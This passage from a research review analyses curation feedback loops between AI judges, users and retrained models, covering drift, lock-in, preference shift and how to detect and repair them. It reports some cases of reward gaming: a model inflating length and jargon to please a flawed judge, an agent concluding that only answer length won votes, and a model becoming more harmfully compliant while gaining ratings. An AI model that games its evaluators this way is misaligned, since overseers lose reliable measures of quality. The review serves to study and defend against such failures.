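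Zhang and colleagues give a similar example with a text model and an image model, but the feedback in theirs is so strong that some deviations from the stable point grow by 64% per round. That loop would never settle, so its stable point can't be used to predict where the models would end up. In linear examples of this type, a system that meets the condition $\kappa < 1$ has very weak feedback. Curation can then backfire only if $u$ was already almost perpendicular to $g$, with a cosine below about 0.07. The condition is sufficient for a loop to settle but not necessary, and the loop in the calculation above settles without meeting it. Reversals can therefore happen in stable systems, but mostly in ones the theorem doesn't cover.

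The same analysis applies to the other model's users. In a simulation with 24 parameters per model, more curation of the first model improved the second model's alignment when the coupling was weak (0.2 on a scale up to 1) and reduced it when the coupling was strong (0.9). The first model's own alignment improved in both cases.

Zhang and colleagues also trained two image models on CIFAR-10, one for users who preferred warm colours and one for users who preferred cool ones. Each model trained on 8,000 images per round, half real and half curated. They then added 2,000 curated images per round for the warm model, which raised its curated share from 50% to 60%. After 54 rounds, the extra images had improved the warm model's score when at most 30% of its synthetic data came from the cool model. In a setting with a larger fraction, they lowered the score, partly because more of the curated images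 came from the cool model, so adding curated data also added images that the warm model's users disliked.

The cool model did badly when at least 40% of its synthetic data came from the warm model, with its score ending near or below zero. When both models relied heavily on each other, neither produced many images its users liked, and extra curation made little difference.

Interaction can also have effects that the usual tests miss. In a third experiment, one small language model summarised long articles while another paraphrased short texts, and each trained only on data from the other. Training hardly changed either model's score on its own task. It did improve each model's outputs, scored by that model's own standard, for the other's test inputs, but nobody would normally evaluate the model on those inputs.

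### A judge that represents many people

A single judge that averages everyone's scores can remove what a minority values, even if it measures every preference correctly. A developer might build such a judge to try to avoid conflicts between parties.

Suppose a model answers in two equally common styles. 90% of people score the first style 2 and the second 1, and the other 10% score the first 0 and the second 3. The average score is 1.8 for the first style and 1.2 for the second. If human value means the average over everyone, the judge has no error, and the loop ends with only the first style. Average human value rises from 1.5 to 1.8, the highest available, so there is no drift by either comparison. But the minority's average falls from 1.5 to 0.

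Choosing a person at random for each pick preserves more of what the minority values. With very many candidates, the second style then settles at 11% of answers, close to the minority's share of the population. The average over everyone is 1.73, slightly lower than with the averaging judge, and the minority's own average is only 0.33. Whether this outcome is better depends on how much weight the developer gives to people who get nothing under the averaging judge.

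Combining users' preferences into a single ranking can cause similar losses without any retraining. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* examines rankings of AI models built from users' paired comparisons, and proposes that no sufficiently large group of users should prefer a model outside the top ranks to every model in them. In simulations based on data from LMArena, a site where users compare chatbots, the standard Bradley–Terry ranking could violate this requirement. A developer who used such a ranking to choose which model's outputs to train on would carry the omission into the next generation of models.

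## Lock-in and why drift is hard to undo

A developer who discovers that a judge has been rewarding the wrong outputs can switch to a better judge. This repairs the loop only if the current model still produces the outputs people wanted and people still want them. A loop is locked in when correcting the judge no longer restores what earlier rounds removed.

### Repair with perfect learning

With perfect learning and unlimited samples, selection makes the outputs it disfavors rarer but never eliminates them. In the four-kinds example, training with the judge that scores judge-pleasing answers 2.5 lowers average human value to 0.00 by generation 6, but a third of the answers are still excellent. If the developer then switches to a judge that scores answers as humans would, average human value rises to 1.72 after one round, 1.98 after two and almost 2 after three. If the new judge chooses between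 pairs, the same recovery takes about five rounds.

Repair is much faster than damage here. The faulty judge scores judge-pleasing answers half a point above excellent ones, so each round multiplies the odds against excellent answers by 1.65. The corrected judge scores excellent answers three points higher, so each round multiplies the odds in their favour by 20. One corrected round therefore undoes six faulty ones. After 20 faulty rounds, only one answer in 2,200 is excellent, but four corrected rounds would bring human value to 1.96.

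### What a finite sample loses

Now suppose that each round retrains on 50,000 picks and that the next model reproduces their exact proportions. An output with no copies among the picks then has probability zero in every later generation. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, gives the chance that a sample of $N$ misses an output with probability $p$:

$$(1-p)^N$$

This is about 37% when $p = 1/N$, so outputs much rarer than one in $N$ will probably disappear. The table shows how many answers of each kind the faulty judge would, on average, leave among 50,000.

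| Generation | Poor | Ordinary | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14,500 | 30,000 | 5,000 |
| 6 | 0.3 | 246 | 16,500 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.9 | 3,160 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 23 |
| 26 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 27 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |

Losing the poor and ordinary answers does no lasting harm, because a corrected judge can still select the excellent ones. The expected number of excellent answers falls below one in generation 27, but they can disappear by chance in any round, and that loss is permanent. The probability that they are gone is about 36% by generation 25, 69% by generation 27 and 92% by generation 30. Once they are gone, every remaining answer pleases the uncorrected judge but is wrong. Human value then stays at −1, because even a perfect judge gives all the answers the same score and cannot select better ones.

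Without a judge, the same loss would take far longer, because an output's expected share stays constant from one generation to the next and its actual share changes only through random sampling. Riis points out that this is the Wright–Fisher process, the standard model of how gene variants spread or die out by chance. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, find that the time a model takes to forget a word grows roughly in proportion to how often the word occurred in the original text. Excellent answers that start with 5,000 copies would therefore last thousands of rounds without a judge, compared with about 27 under the faulty one.

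Larger samples also help less when a judge selects the answers. The share of excellent answers shrinks exponentially, so ten times as many picks would delay their loss by only 4.6 rounds.

Real models don't exactly reproduce the proportions in their training data. A neural language model gives some probability to text it has never seen, which may preserve a rare answer, but other models lose rare outputs faster than they would by chance alone. In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026), an image model collapsed faster than the Wright–Fisher process predicts because it concentrated on its most common outputs.

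When a model is trained on its own output, combinations of words can also disappear before the words themselves do, so a count of the vocabulary would miss much of the loss. Riis fitted a simple model, which predicts each word from the two before it, to Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction, then repeatedly refitted it to its own output. Over ten generations of 120,000 tokens each, rare word sequences disappeared and the model had to rely on shorter contexts, which made its text more generic.

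Counting outputs by category can be just as misleading. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) retrained image models on Fashion-MNIST, a standard set of clothing pictures, while randomly perturbing some of the generated data. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The perturbation had caused the classifier to label other images as bags, while making the typical bags less typical. Each round included fresh real data, so some runs could recover later. No judge selected the images, but the same problem could arise in a curated loop if the developer tracks only broad categories.

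### When people's preferences move

In the cases discussed so far, the people whose intent matters keep the same preferences. Wei and colleagues instead analyse a loop in which users select the outputs and gradually come to like what the model shows them.

They describe each output $x$ by a list of features $\varphi(x)$, scaled to length 1, and users' preferences by a list of weights $u_t$ on those features. The score of an output is $\tau\langle u_t, \varphi(x)\rangle$, where the angle brackets multiply matching entries and add the results. The constant $\tau$ determines how sharply users distinguish between outputs. After each round, preferences move towards the average features of the new model's outputs, $\bar\varphi_{t+1}$:

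$$u_{t+1} = (1-\beta)\,u_t + \beta\,\bar\varphi_{t+1}$$

The adaptation rate $\beta$ is close to 0 for users who hardly change and 1 for users who fully adopt whatever the model shows them.

When the model trains only on users' picks, the loop can end at any output. Once the model produces only $x$ and the users' weights equal $\varphi(x)$, neither changes again. Which output the loop ends at depends on how common each output is at the start, how much users like it and how quickly they adapt.

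How fast users adapt can determine which of two outputs, A and B, replaces the other. Suppose the features of A and B have nothing in common, $\tau$ is 1 and users choose among very many candidates. At the start, the model produces A 90% of the time, but users score A at 0.4 and B at 0.6. If users adapt slowly, with $\beta = 0.01$, B becomes more common than A after 15 rounds and eventually replaces it. If $\beta$ is 0.5, users prefer A after the first round, and A replaces B.

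In the fast case, a developer who surveyed users at the end would find that the model produces what they like best, because their preferences have changed to match it. By the users' original preferences, the final model scores 0.4, slightly less than the first model's 0.42 and well below the 0.6 available from B. This may not be a loss, since people can learn to appreciate something they would endorse on reflection. But the developer can't tell from the survey alone whether users learned in this way or just got used to the output.

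Wei and colleagues prove that an output takes over if it starts with a large enough advantage. When features don't overlap, the output must start with more than seven eighths of the total, even with unlimited candidates, and users' weights must be within 0.25 of its features. With $\tau = 5$ and only two candidates per choice, it must start with more than 99.99%. The theorem therefore shows that near-dominance is stable, which is weaker than the paper's statement that any slight preference eventually wins.

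### How much reference data gives a single end point

Mixing in reference data can make the end point independent of the start. If $w$ is again the curated share, Wei and colleagues prove that model and users converge to a single equilibrium from any starting point if

$$w\,(L_p + 2L_u) < 1, \qquad L_p = 2e^{2\tau}(2+e^{2\tau}), \qquad L_u = 2\tau e^{4\tau}$$

The constants $L_p$ and $L_u$ limit how strongly a change in the model or in users' preferences can affect the next model. The curated share must be below 0.28% with $\tau = 1$, and below one part in ten billion with $\tau = 5$, the value in the main experiments.

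A simpler argument gives a more useful limit when the number of candidates $K$ is small. If two models differ by a total variation distance $d$, the groups of $K$ candidates they produce differ by at most $Kd$. Moving every score by at most $\delta$ changes the distribution of the users' choice by at most $\delta/2$. Replacing $L_p$ with $K$ and $L_u$ with $\tau/2$ in the same proof gives

$$w < \frac{1}{K+\tau}$$

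which is 11% for four candidates and $\tau = 5$. Compared with the limit of $1/K$ for a fixed judge, the extra $\tau$ is the price of letting preferences move.

The experiments used simulated users. On CIFAR-10, users who initially wanted airplanes raised the share of airplanes in the output from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds, while users who initially wanted cats moved the model towards cats. GPT-2 behaved similarly on news texts. When users initially preferred sports stories, those made up over 90% of its output after ten rounds.

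These runs were a weak test of changing tastes because $\beta$ was only 0.01. After 20 rounds, the original values still made up 82% of users' weights, so a fixed judge would have produced much the same result. A run with $\beta = 0.3$ was a better test. Users' preferences first spread across the classes the model was producing, which weakened selection. As airplanes became more common, preferences returned to airplanes and the concentration resumed, more slowly than before.

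When 90% of the training data was real, the output was split nearly equally among the classes under both starting preferences. Wei and colleagues take this as support for a single equilibrium, but the curated share of 10% was far above their theorem's limit. The mixture also forces similar results, because with perfect learning each class must make up between 9% and 19% of the output whatever the users prefer. The two groups of users still had very different preferences when the runs ended.

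### Choosing the reference data

Wei and colleagues also ask how to keep chosen features in the output at the lowest cost. A developer sets a minimum for each feature and a price for each type of reference sample. For each candidate value of $w$, a linear program (a standard method for minimising a cost under linear constraints) finds the cheapest mix of reference data that meets the minimums even if selection contributes as little as possible to those features. The developer then picks the cheapest combination of $w$ and data mix.

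In one test, four protected classes (frogs, horses, ships and trucks) each had to make up at least 8% of the output. Their images cost 25–30 units each, compared with 1 for airplanes and cars. The method chose a curated share of 67% and devoted 97% of the reference data to the protected classes. All four stayed above the minimum after 20 rounds, at a cost of 44,043 per round. An even mix of classes with a curated share of 20% also met the minimum but cost 65,600. With a curated share of 50%, the even mix cost 41,000, but all four protected classes fell below the minimum.

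The guarantee comes from the reference data alone, so it holds however users' tastes change, but it requires the model to learn accurately. GPT-2 reproduced only about three eighths of the predicted share of world news, so the researchers raised the target in the linear program to compensate. World news still reached only 14.0%, below the required 15%.

### Have people and language models locked each other in?

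*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people's beliefs and language models reinforce each other in this way outside simulations. It uses "lock-in" to mean the entrenchment of a belief in a population, which is broader than the loss of outputs from a model.

In a mathematical model of lock-in, one AI system and $N-1$ people estimate an unknown number from noisy measurements. The AI combines people's beliefs, and people treat its answer as independent evidence although it already contains their own views. The AI gives each person's belief a weight $\lambda_1$, and people give the AI's a weight $\lambda_2$. Each time a piece of evidence travels from people to the AI and back, its weight is multiplied by $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$. If this product is above 1, recycled evidence grows exponentially while new measurements add only a steady amount, so early errors are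 permanent. With 100 people, this happens whenever both weights exceed 0.1.

Qiu and colleagues prove only that the group's belief almost never settles on the exact true value, though they describe this as convergence to a false belief. The final estimate is a weighted average of everyone's measurements, so in a large group it may be very close to the truth. Confidence keeps growing whatever the size of the error, so the group becomes unable to correct it.

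They also used GPT-4.1-Nano to simulate 100 people with views on four controversial topics. The simulated people repeatedly consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which summarised their views. On a scale from 0 to 1, opinions on all four topics ended near 0.1 or 0.9. But the researchers told the simulated people how far to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence, so the result may reflect how readily a language model defers to a source it has been told to trust.

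The evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a public record of conversations with ChatGPT models through a free website. Qiu and colleagues started with 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users over about a year. Before running their tests, they removed 97,809 conversations that looked automated. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree of related topics and measured how widely each set of concepts spread across the tree. Their main measure covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

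Over the whole period, diversity on this measure fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The stronger result is that the trend in diversity turned downward by a statistically significant amount at each of three dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model, though one of these changes was less consistent under other measures of diversity. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for who they were, all six measures pointed towards less diversity, but only two results were significant, and the result for the main measure was not ($p = 0.07$).

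These data can't establish the full loop. Nobody knows whether the new versions had learned from users like these, and a new version may change what people ask without changing what they believe. Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain what caused the drops and call for randomised experiments.

Another explanation is that the mix of users changed. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared WildChat with conversations from about 12,000 Microsoft Bing Copilot users. Individual Copilot users barely changed their habits, while changes in the population were about three times as large, mainly because newcomers behaved differently from earlier users. They also found that WildChat contains unusually many highly active and proficient users. If the same applies to diversity, a fall in the total needn't mean anyone's views narrowed. The analysis of individual users best addresses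 this objection, but its results are the weakest. However, Hicke and Tomlinson measured tasks and writing habits, so people's values could still have changed.

There is better evidence for influence in one direction, from AI to people. Qiu and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which AI systems amplified people's biases or reduced the variety of their opinions, although many used artificial tasks. These experiments don't retrain the AI on data from the people it has influenced, so they don't test the full feedback loop.

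### Repairing a locked-in loop

The available repairs differ in what they can recover. The table shows the results of applying a perfect judge with unlimited candidates to the four-kinds example from several starting points. The archive contains equal numbers of unselected outputs from each of generations 0 to 30.

| Starting point for repair | Human value after one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
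| Generation 6 | 1.72 | 2.00 |
| Generation 30, with excellent answers lost | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| First model | 1.17 | 1.76 |
| Archive of generations 0–30 | 1.15 | 1.97 |
| Generation 30 plus 1% new excellent answers | −0.49 | 1.96 |

Restarting from the first model works at any time, but it is slower than continuing while excellent answers survive. The faulty judge was right about poor and ordinary answers, and a restart brings those back. The archive keeps some of that progress because it includes the early generations, in which excellent answers were most common. These figures assume perfect learning. In Wolf and colleagues' iterated RLHF experiment, strongly overoptimised models failed to recover under new judges, which favours restarting in practice.

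An archive of training data needs to include early generations, not just recent ones. In *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran simulations without a judge in which each generation trained on only a few samples. When the training data came from a fixed number of recent models, total collapse to a single output was slower but still happened. When it came from all past models, only one run in 100 collapsed within 500 generations. If a judge selects the training data, developers should also archive the rejected candidates, because a judge that underrates good outputs will have rejected them.

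Drawing more samples from the current model can recover lost answers only if the model still gives them some probability. If excellent answers survive at their expected share in generation 27, a developer needs about 220,000 samples for a 95% chance of finding one, and each further faulty round raises that number by 65%. Merging the model with another that still has a lost ability can also restore it, as *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* describes, but models trained with the same judge are likely to have lost the same abilities.

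New human-made data can restore outputs that no model or archive contains. In the example, 500 new excellent answers among 50,000 are enough if the developer also corrects the judge. If the developer keeps the faulty judge, the expected number of excellent answers falls below one again after 13 rounds.

None of these repairs restores users' original preferences. Old comparisons can show what people used to choose, and people who haven't used the model can provide a second standard, but if current users do the selecting, training will still follow their new tastes. In the case with outputs A and B, changing what users see can reverse the shift. If fast-adapting users have come to want only A, and the developer replaces the model with one that produces B 90% of the time, they prefer B again after two rounds. The developer is then deciding what users should come to like. Wei and colleagues acknowledge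 that their method for choosing reference data also works regardless of what it is used to preserve, and that someone could use it to filter out specific content.

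## Measuring drift across generations

Drift is easiest to correct while good outputs are still common, so a developer needs to notice it within a few rounds. A fixed judge's score can't reveal drift, because it rises whether the outputs are getting better or worse. Detecting drift requires information from outside the loop, usually from people.

### Why a validated judge goes stale

Developers often validate a judge once, by checking how well it agrees with people on a sample of outputs. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) did this with 1,994 items, each rated by three people, and classed 27 language models as human-level judges. Such a result applies only to outputs like those in the sample, and judge-curated training changes the model's outputs.

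The table shows the effect in the four-kinds example with unlimited candidates. Agreement is measured on pairs of current outputs that differ in kind. For the human win rates, raters always choose the answer with the higher human value, and ties count as half a win.

| Generation | Judge agrees with humans | Win rate over first model, by judge | Win rate over first model, by humans | Win rate over previous model, by humans | Average human value |
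|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.4% | – | – | – | 0.79 |
| 1 | 85.4% | 65.4% | 62.1% | 62.1% | 1.07 |
| 2 | 64.2% | 79.4% | 67.7% | 57.9% | 1.19 |
| 3 | 34.5% | 89.1% | 64.6% | 51.2% | 1.05 |
| 4 | 11.9% | 94.1% | 55.1% | 45.8% | 0.74 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 96.3% | 43.4% | 43.8% | 0.36 |

Agreement falls from 96% to 64% in two rounds and to 12% in four, although the judge never changes. By generation 4, most pairs with two different kinds of answer contain an excellent one and a judge-pleasing one, and the judge picks the wrong one in all of those pairs.

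*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar decline in a commercial system. Meta developed 15 versions of a chat model for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and kept retraining the reward model on new human comparisons. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 picked people's preferred answer 72.5% of the time on that month's batch, but only 56–58% on the next three batches. When annotators chatted with the model live, accuracy fell from 60.8% to about 50%, no better than guessing. Retraining on each new batch recovered most of the lost accuracy. The mix of users and the annotators' questions also changed over time, so the chat model's own drift may explain only part of the decline. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) finds that judges trained on weaker models' answers lose accuracy on stronger models' answers, and recommends retraining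 them on new answers.

A validation sample can also mislead from the start if it mixes answers to many prompts. A judge may recognise which prompts tend to get good answers and still be unable to choose between answers to the same prompt. In a pilot experiment in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), judge scores correlated at 0.70 with the reference scores overall, but the judge picked the best of four answers only 27.4% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Selection compares answers to the same prompt, so a validation test should do the same.

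### Blind comparisons between generations

The most direct test of drift is to show people two answers to the same prompt, one from the newest model and one from an earlier model, without telling them which is which. Using the same prompts in every round prevents a change in the prompts from being mistaken for a change in the model.

To tell a win rate of $p$ from 50%, with 80% power at the 5% significance level, a developer needs about

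$$n = \frac{\left(1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right)^2}{(p-0.5)^2}$$

comparisons, not counting ties. That is about 190 for a win rate of 60%, 780 for 55% and 4,900 for 52%. The formula assumes independent comparisons, so 800 comparisons on 100 prompts provide less information than 800 on different prompts.

Small samples detect only large differences. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) reports a blind check of 20 examples in which later versions of a judge reasoned better in 55% of cases and early versions in 10%. A gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance, but 20 comparisons have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only when the true win rate is about 80% or higher.

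Small losses in each generation can therefore add up undetected. Suppose that people prefer each new model to its predecessor only 48% of the time. A test with 780 comparisons has a 20% chance of detecting this, and the chance that five such tests, one per generation, all miss it is about a third. If the odds multiply from one generation to the next, as the Bradley–Terry model implies, the fifth successor wins only 40% of comparisons with the original model. About 190 comparisons between those two models would be enough to detect that.

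In Nie and colleagues' human comparisons before the public launch, each new version won only 50.2% to 52.5% of the time against its predecessor. Distinguishing a 52.5% win rate from 50% takes about 3,100 comparisons, and distinguishing 50.2% from 50% would take about 490,000. Cumulative progress was much clearer against a fixed opponent, GPT-4o, where the win rate rose from 37.4% for version 3 to 46.2% for version 7. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that rise corresponds to an average win rate of 52.3% per step, in line with the direct comparisons. The reward model overestimated the gains, predicting 53.6–57.6% per step. Four steps of that size would have brought version 7 to between 52% and 67% against GPT-4o.

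Each new model can beat its predecessor and still lose to the first model, so a comparison with the first model is also necessary. Suppose the first model's answers are worth 3, 5 or 7 to people, equally often, the second model's 1, 6 or 8, and the third model's 2, 4 or 9. Each new model beats the one before it in five of the nine possible pairings of answers, but the third loses to the first in five of nine. *Latent Principle Discovery for Language Model Self-Improvement* (2025) reports a language-model judge's win rates against both the initial model and the previous one, and treats a win rate above 50% against the previous model as continued self-improvement.

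Win rates also don't measure how much better or worse an answer is. In the four-kinds example, generation 3 beats generation 2 in 51.2% of comparisons, although its average human value is lower. Generation 4 still beats the first model 55.1% of the time, even though its average value is below the first model's. Most of its answers are slightly better than the first model's, but many are much worse. To measure average value, people need to grade the answers as well as choose between them.

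### A common reference model

When the same people can't compare all the generations, a fixed reference model can link separate rounds of rating. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this method over two generations. Ten AI agents each trained a language model from the same base model, and visitors to a conference and a website compared the results blind. Each agent then received the votes on its model and had three more days to improve it before a second round of comparisons. An unchanged NVIDIA model served as the reference in both rounds.

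After statistical adjustment for length and formatting, eight of the ten models gained rating points relative to the reference. The median gain was 28 points, equivalent to a win rate of about 54%. But the first round had only 795 votes that counted towards the ratings, or about 145 per model, so the standard error on a single model's win rate is about 4 percentage points. For individual models, only the largest changes are therefore convincing, such as the 172-point gain for the model that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash trained.

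That model's median answer had grown from 61 tokens to 508. Longer answers won 72% of decisive votes in the first round, and one agent concluded from its data that length was the only way to influence votes. The model trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash gained 68 rating points even though it became more likely to comply with harmful requests, with its score on a test of harmful compliance rising from 2.6 to 24.5. Ordinary users rarely ask the questions in such a test, so their votes can't replace the test.

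### Graded answers and the next round

Comparing generations reveals harm only after it has happened. The sign of the covariance between human value and $e^{r_J}$, where $r_J$ is the judge's score, shows whether the next round of training will raise or lower average human value. To estimate this covariance, the developer has people grade a random sample of the current model's answers and compares their grades with $e^{r_J}$.

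In the four-kinds example, the correlation between human value and $e^{r_J}$ is 0.64 for the first model, 0.23 for generation 1 and −0.26 for generation 2. A developer who measures it at generation 2 can therefore predict the decline before it starts. The plain correlation between human value and judge score is only −0.01 at generation 2, so exponentiating the score matters when there are many candidates. With few candidates, the developer should instead use the growth factor $H$, which they can estimate by drawing groups of candidates and recording the judge's choices.

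About 280 graded answers are enough to detect the negative covariance in generation 2 with 80% power. Detecting the fall in average value after the next round would take about 1,100 graded answers from each of the two generations. However, the covariance predicts only one round ahead, and the sample can miss rare outputs with very high scores.

The rolling correlation between judge score and true reward over recent outputs can also measure drift. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) calculated it for a language model they trained by reinforcement learning on legal questions. They deliberately used a poor judge, which rewarded citations, legal jargon and length. The judge's average score rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the rolling correlation stayed near zero and ended at −0.02. The model's accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%.

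The average true reward barely reflected this collapse, because it counted a correct answer as 1, a wrong one as −1 and a missing one as 0. On the test given before and after training, the average would have fallen only from 0.10 to about 0.04. The share of responses with a properly formatted answer showed the collapse far more clearly, falling from 90.0% to 10.9%. Responses had grown so long that they hit the length limit before reaching the answer.

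A rolling correlation can also hide a problem if its window covers several generations. If human value and judge score both rose in the early rounds, that shared trend makes them look related. In the four-kinds example, pooling equal numbers of outputs from generations 0 to 2 gives a correlation of 0.40, although the correlation within generation 2 is almost zero. The window should therefore contain outputs from only one generation.

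### Gold reward models and score distributions

A gold reward model can score thousands of answers in every round, which makes small changes visible with little effort. But it makes its own errors, and it can't reveal errors it shares with the judge. It may also become less accurate as the loop produces answers unlike its training data, so people need to recheck it on each generation.

Comparing two imperfect judges can still give a useful warning. Nie and colleagues tracked the win rates that reward models gave each new version. Version 12's were 70.7% on users' conversations and 43.7% on internal ones. In a test with real users, that version barely changed how many people used the product and reduced how much they used it by 2.9%. They concluded that training had overfitted the reward model, and they now aim for win rates of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning.

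A fixed win-rate threshold wouldn't work in the four-kinds example. The judge gives generations 1 to 5 win rates of 65%, 66%, 64%, 60% and 58% over their predecessors. A 65% threshold would flag the first two rounds, which help, and pass the next three, which harm. The disagreement between the two reward models is probably the more useful part of Nie and colleagues' warning system.

Wolf and colleagues argue that average scores miss differences among the highest-scoring answers, which affect training most. They therefore compare the whole distributions of judge and gold scores, using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). If $a$ and $a'$ are two judge scores and $b$ and $b'$ two gold scores, all drawn at random, then

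$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(a,a')] + \mathbb{E}[k(b,b')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)]$$

where $k$ measures how close two scores are. With a suitable $k$, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Wolf and colleagues first put both sets of scores on a common scale, so that a harmless rescaling doesn't count as a difference.

The iterated RLHF experiment measured the MMD every 300 training steps on 2,000 held-out instructions. In each of the four rounds, the MMD first fell, then rose again as the model moved far from its starting point, with the fastest rise in the first round. The rise revealed a mismatch that the average scores did not show.

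The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the judge's scores and the human scores doesn't depend on which answer received which score. A judge that gave the right set of scores to the wrong answers would have an MMD of zero, even if it ranked the worst answer first. A developer should therefore also check how well the judge's and human scores for each answer correlate.

### Measures that need no human labels

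Developers can estimate the KL divergence from the first model by averaging $\log(p_t(x)/p_0(x))$ over the current model's outputs. This measures how far the model has moved, but not whether it has improved. By generation 4 of the four-kinds example, the divergence is 2.2 nats and average human value is 0.74. If the judge scores the fourth kind 1.9 instead of 2.5, the divergence is 1.7 nats and human value is 1.73. A sudden jump in divergence is a good reason to collect more human labels, but a small divergence isn't evidence of safety.

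Features such as length, lists and refusals are also easy to track. Nie and colleagues compared these features in chosen and rejected answers, which can reveal a bias before training amplifies it. Average length stayed between about 50 and 65 tokens over the 15 versions, but emoji use rose sharply in versions 11 and 12. The team then changed its annotation guidelines and training data, and emoji use fell again. This approach works only for features someone has thought to measure, and a change in a feature may be an improvement.

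Diversity can fall because the model is losing good outputs or because it is losing bad ones. In the four-kinds example, the entropy across kinds starts at 0.94 and is still 0.87 in generation 4. With the judge that scores the fourth kind 1.9, entropy falls to 0.53 by generation 4 because most answers are excellent. Diversity is more useful as a warning of lock-in, especially if the developer tracks specific outputs that people want to keep.

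### Combining a few human labels with many judge scores

A developer can use the judge to reduce the cost of human labels without trusting it completely. Prediction-powered inference starts with the judge's average prediction over a large sample and corrects it with a small labelled one. If $f(S_i)$ is the human value predicted from judge score $S_i$, and $Y_j$ is a human label, the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(S_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(Y_j - f(S_j)\right)$$

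The second average measures the judge's error on the current model, provided the developer chose the labelled outputs at random and didn't use them to fit $f$. A refined version adjusts how much weight the predictions get.

With unlimited judge scores and the best weight, the judge reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction $\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between judge score and human value over the current outputs. In the four-kinds example, the reduction is 71% for the first model, 22% for generation 1 and almost zero for generation 2. By generation 4 it is back to 45%, because the judge is wrong so consistently that its scores are informative again.

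Using a model as a judge may save few human labels, even before the training loop begins. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with 68.3% of human preferences in a large set of chatbot comparisons. If wins and losses are equally common, its judgments have a correlation of about 0.37 with human preferences, which reduces the number of human labels needed by only 13%.

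Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, test whether a judge's calibration still holds for new models. They fit $f$ to predict the label $Y$ from the judge's score $S$, using labelled outputs from one model, then check on a small labelled sample from each new model whether the average of $Y - f(S)$ is zero. In a test on 4,961 prompts and five model configurations, with labels for 5% of the outputs, the method ranked pairs of configurations correctly 99% of the time, at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything. The check also detected a deliberately unhelpful configuration, whose true average was 0.31 below the prediction. Confidence intervals based on raw judge scores never contained the true value in 50 repetitions, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. GPT-5 supplied the labels, so these figures measure how well the method predicts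 another model's verdicts rather than people's.

The same check works in the four-kinds example. Suppose the developer requires $f$ to rise with the judge score, one option Landesberg and Narayan describe. Excellent and judge-pleasing answers then get the same predicted value, 1.73, their average in the first model. For generation 2, the prediction is 1.41 and the true value is 1.19, a gap that about 150 labels would be enough to detect. For generation 4, the prediction is 1.68 and the true value is 0.74.

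For win rates, a developer can correct for the judge's error rates instead. If the judge recognises a real win with probability $q_1$ and a real loss with probability $q_0$, and reports a win rate of $w$, the corrected rate is

$$\frac{w + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses $q_0 = 0.7$ and $q_1 = 0.9$ in a simulation. A judge with those accuracy rates would report a 60% win rate between two equally good models, and the formula corrects this to 50%.

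The correction fails if the error rates come from an earlier generation. In the four-kinds example, the judge gives generation 4 a win rate of 94% over the first model. Setting $q_0$ and $q_1$ to the original agreement rate of 96.4% raises this estimate to 98%, but the true rate is 55%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that even moderate differences in error rates between models can distort estimates, especially those that compare models.

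Most of these methods also assume that earlier results don't influence which pairs people compare. Huang and colleagues broke this assumption by collecting more votes on pairs of models with similar ratings. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the approach to such cases.

### The limits of human ratings

People often disagree about which answer is better. Nie and colleagues had three annotators label the same pairs and trained reward models on the results. When tested on one randomly chosen label per pair, the models seemed to have improved from about 59% accuracy to 61.5% at best. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, accuracy rose from about 67% to 71–73%, so disagreement had hidden most of the improvement. However, testing only on unanimous pairs leaves out the close decisions that become more common in late rounds.

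Disagreement also increases the number of comparisons a test needs. If raters randomly pick the wrong answer 20% of the time, a true win rate of 55% appears as 53%, and detecting it takes about 2,200 comparisons instead of 780.

How much people agree depends on the task. Annotators in *Judge's Verdict* had an average Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found much weaker agreement on creative tasks. The correlation between a judge's scores and the average of three raters was 0.58 for generated images but 0.16 for invented acronyms, and overall the raters agreed with one another about as poorly as the judge agreed with them. The paper also found that users' ratings reflected their expectations more than a model's performance, which is a reason to hide each answer's origin from raters.

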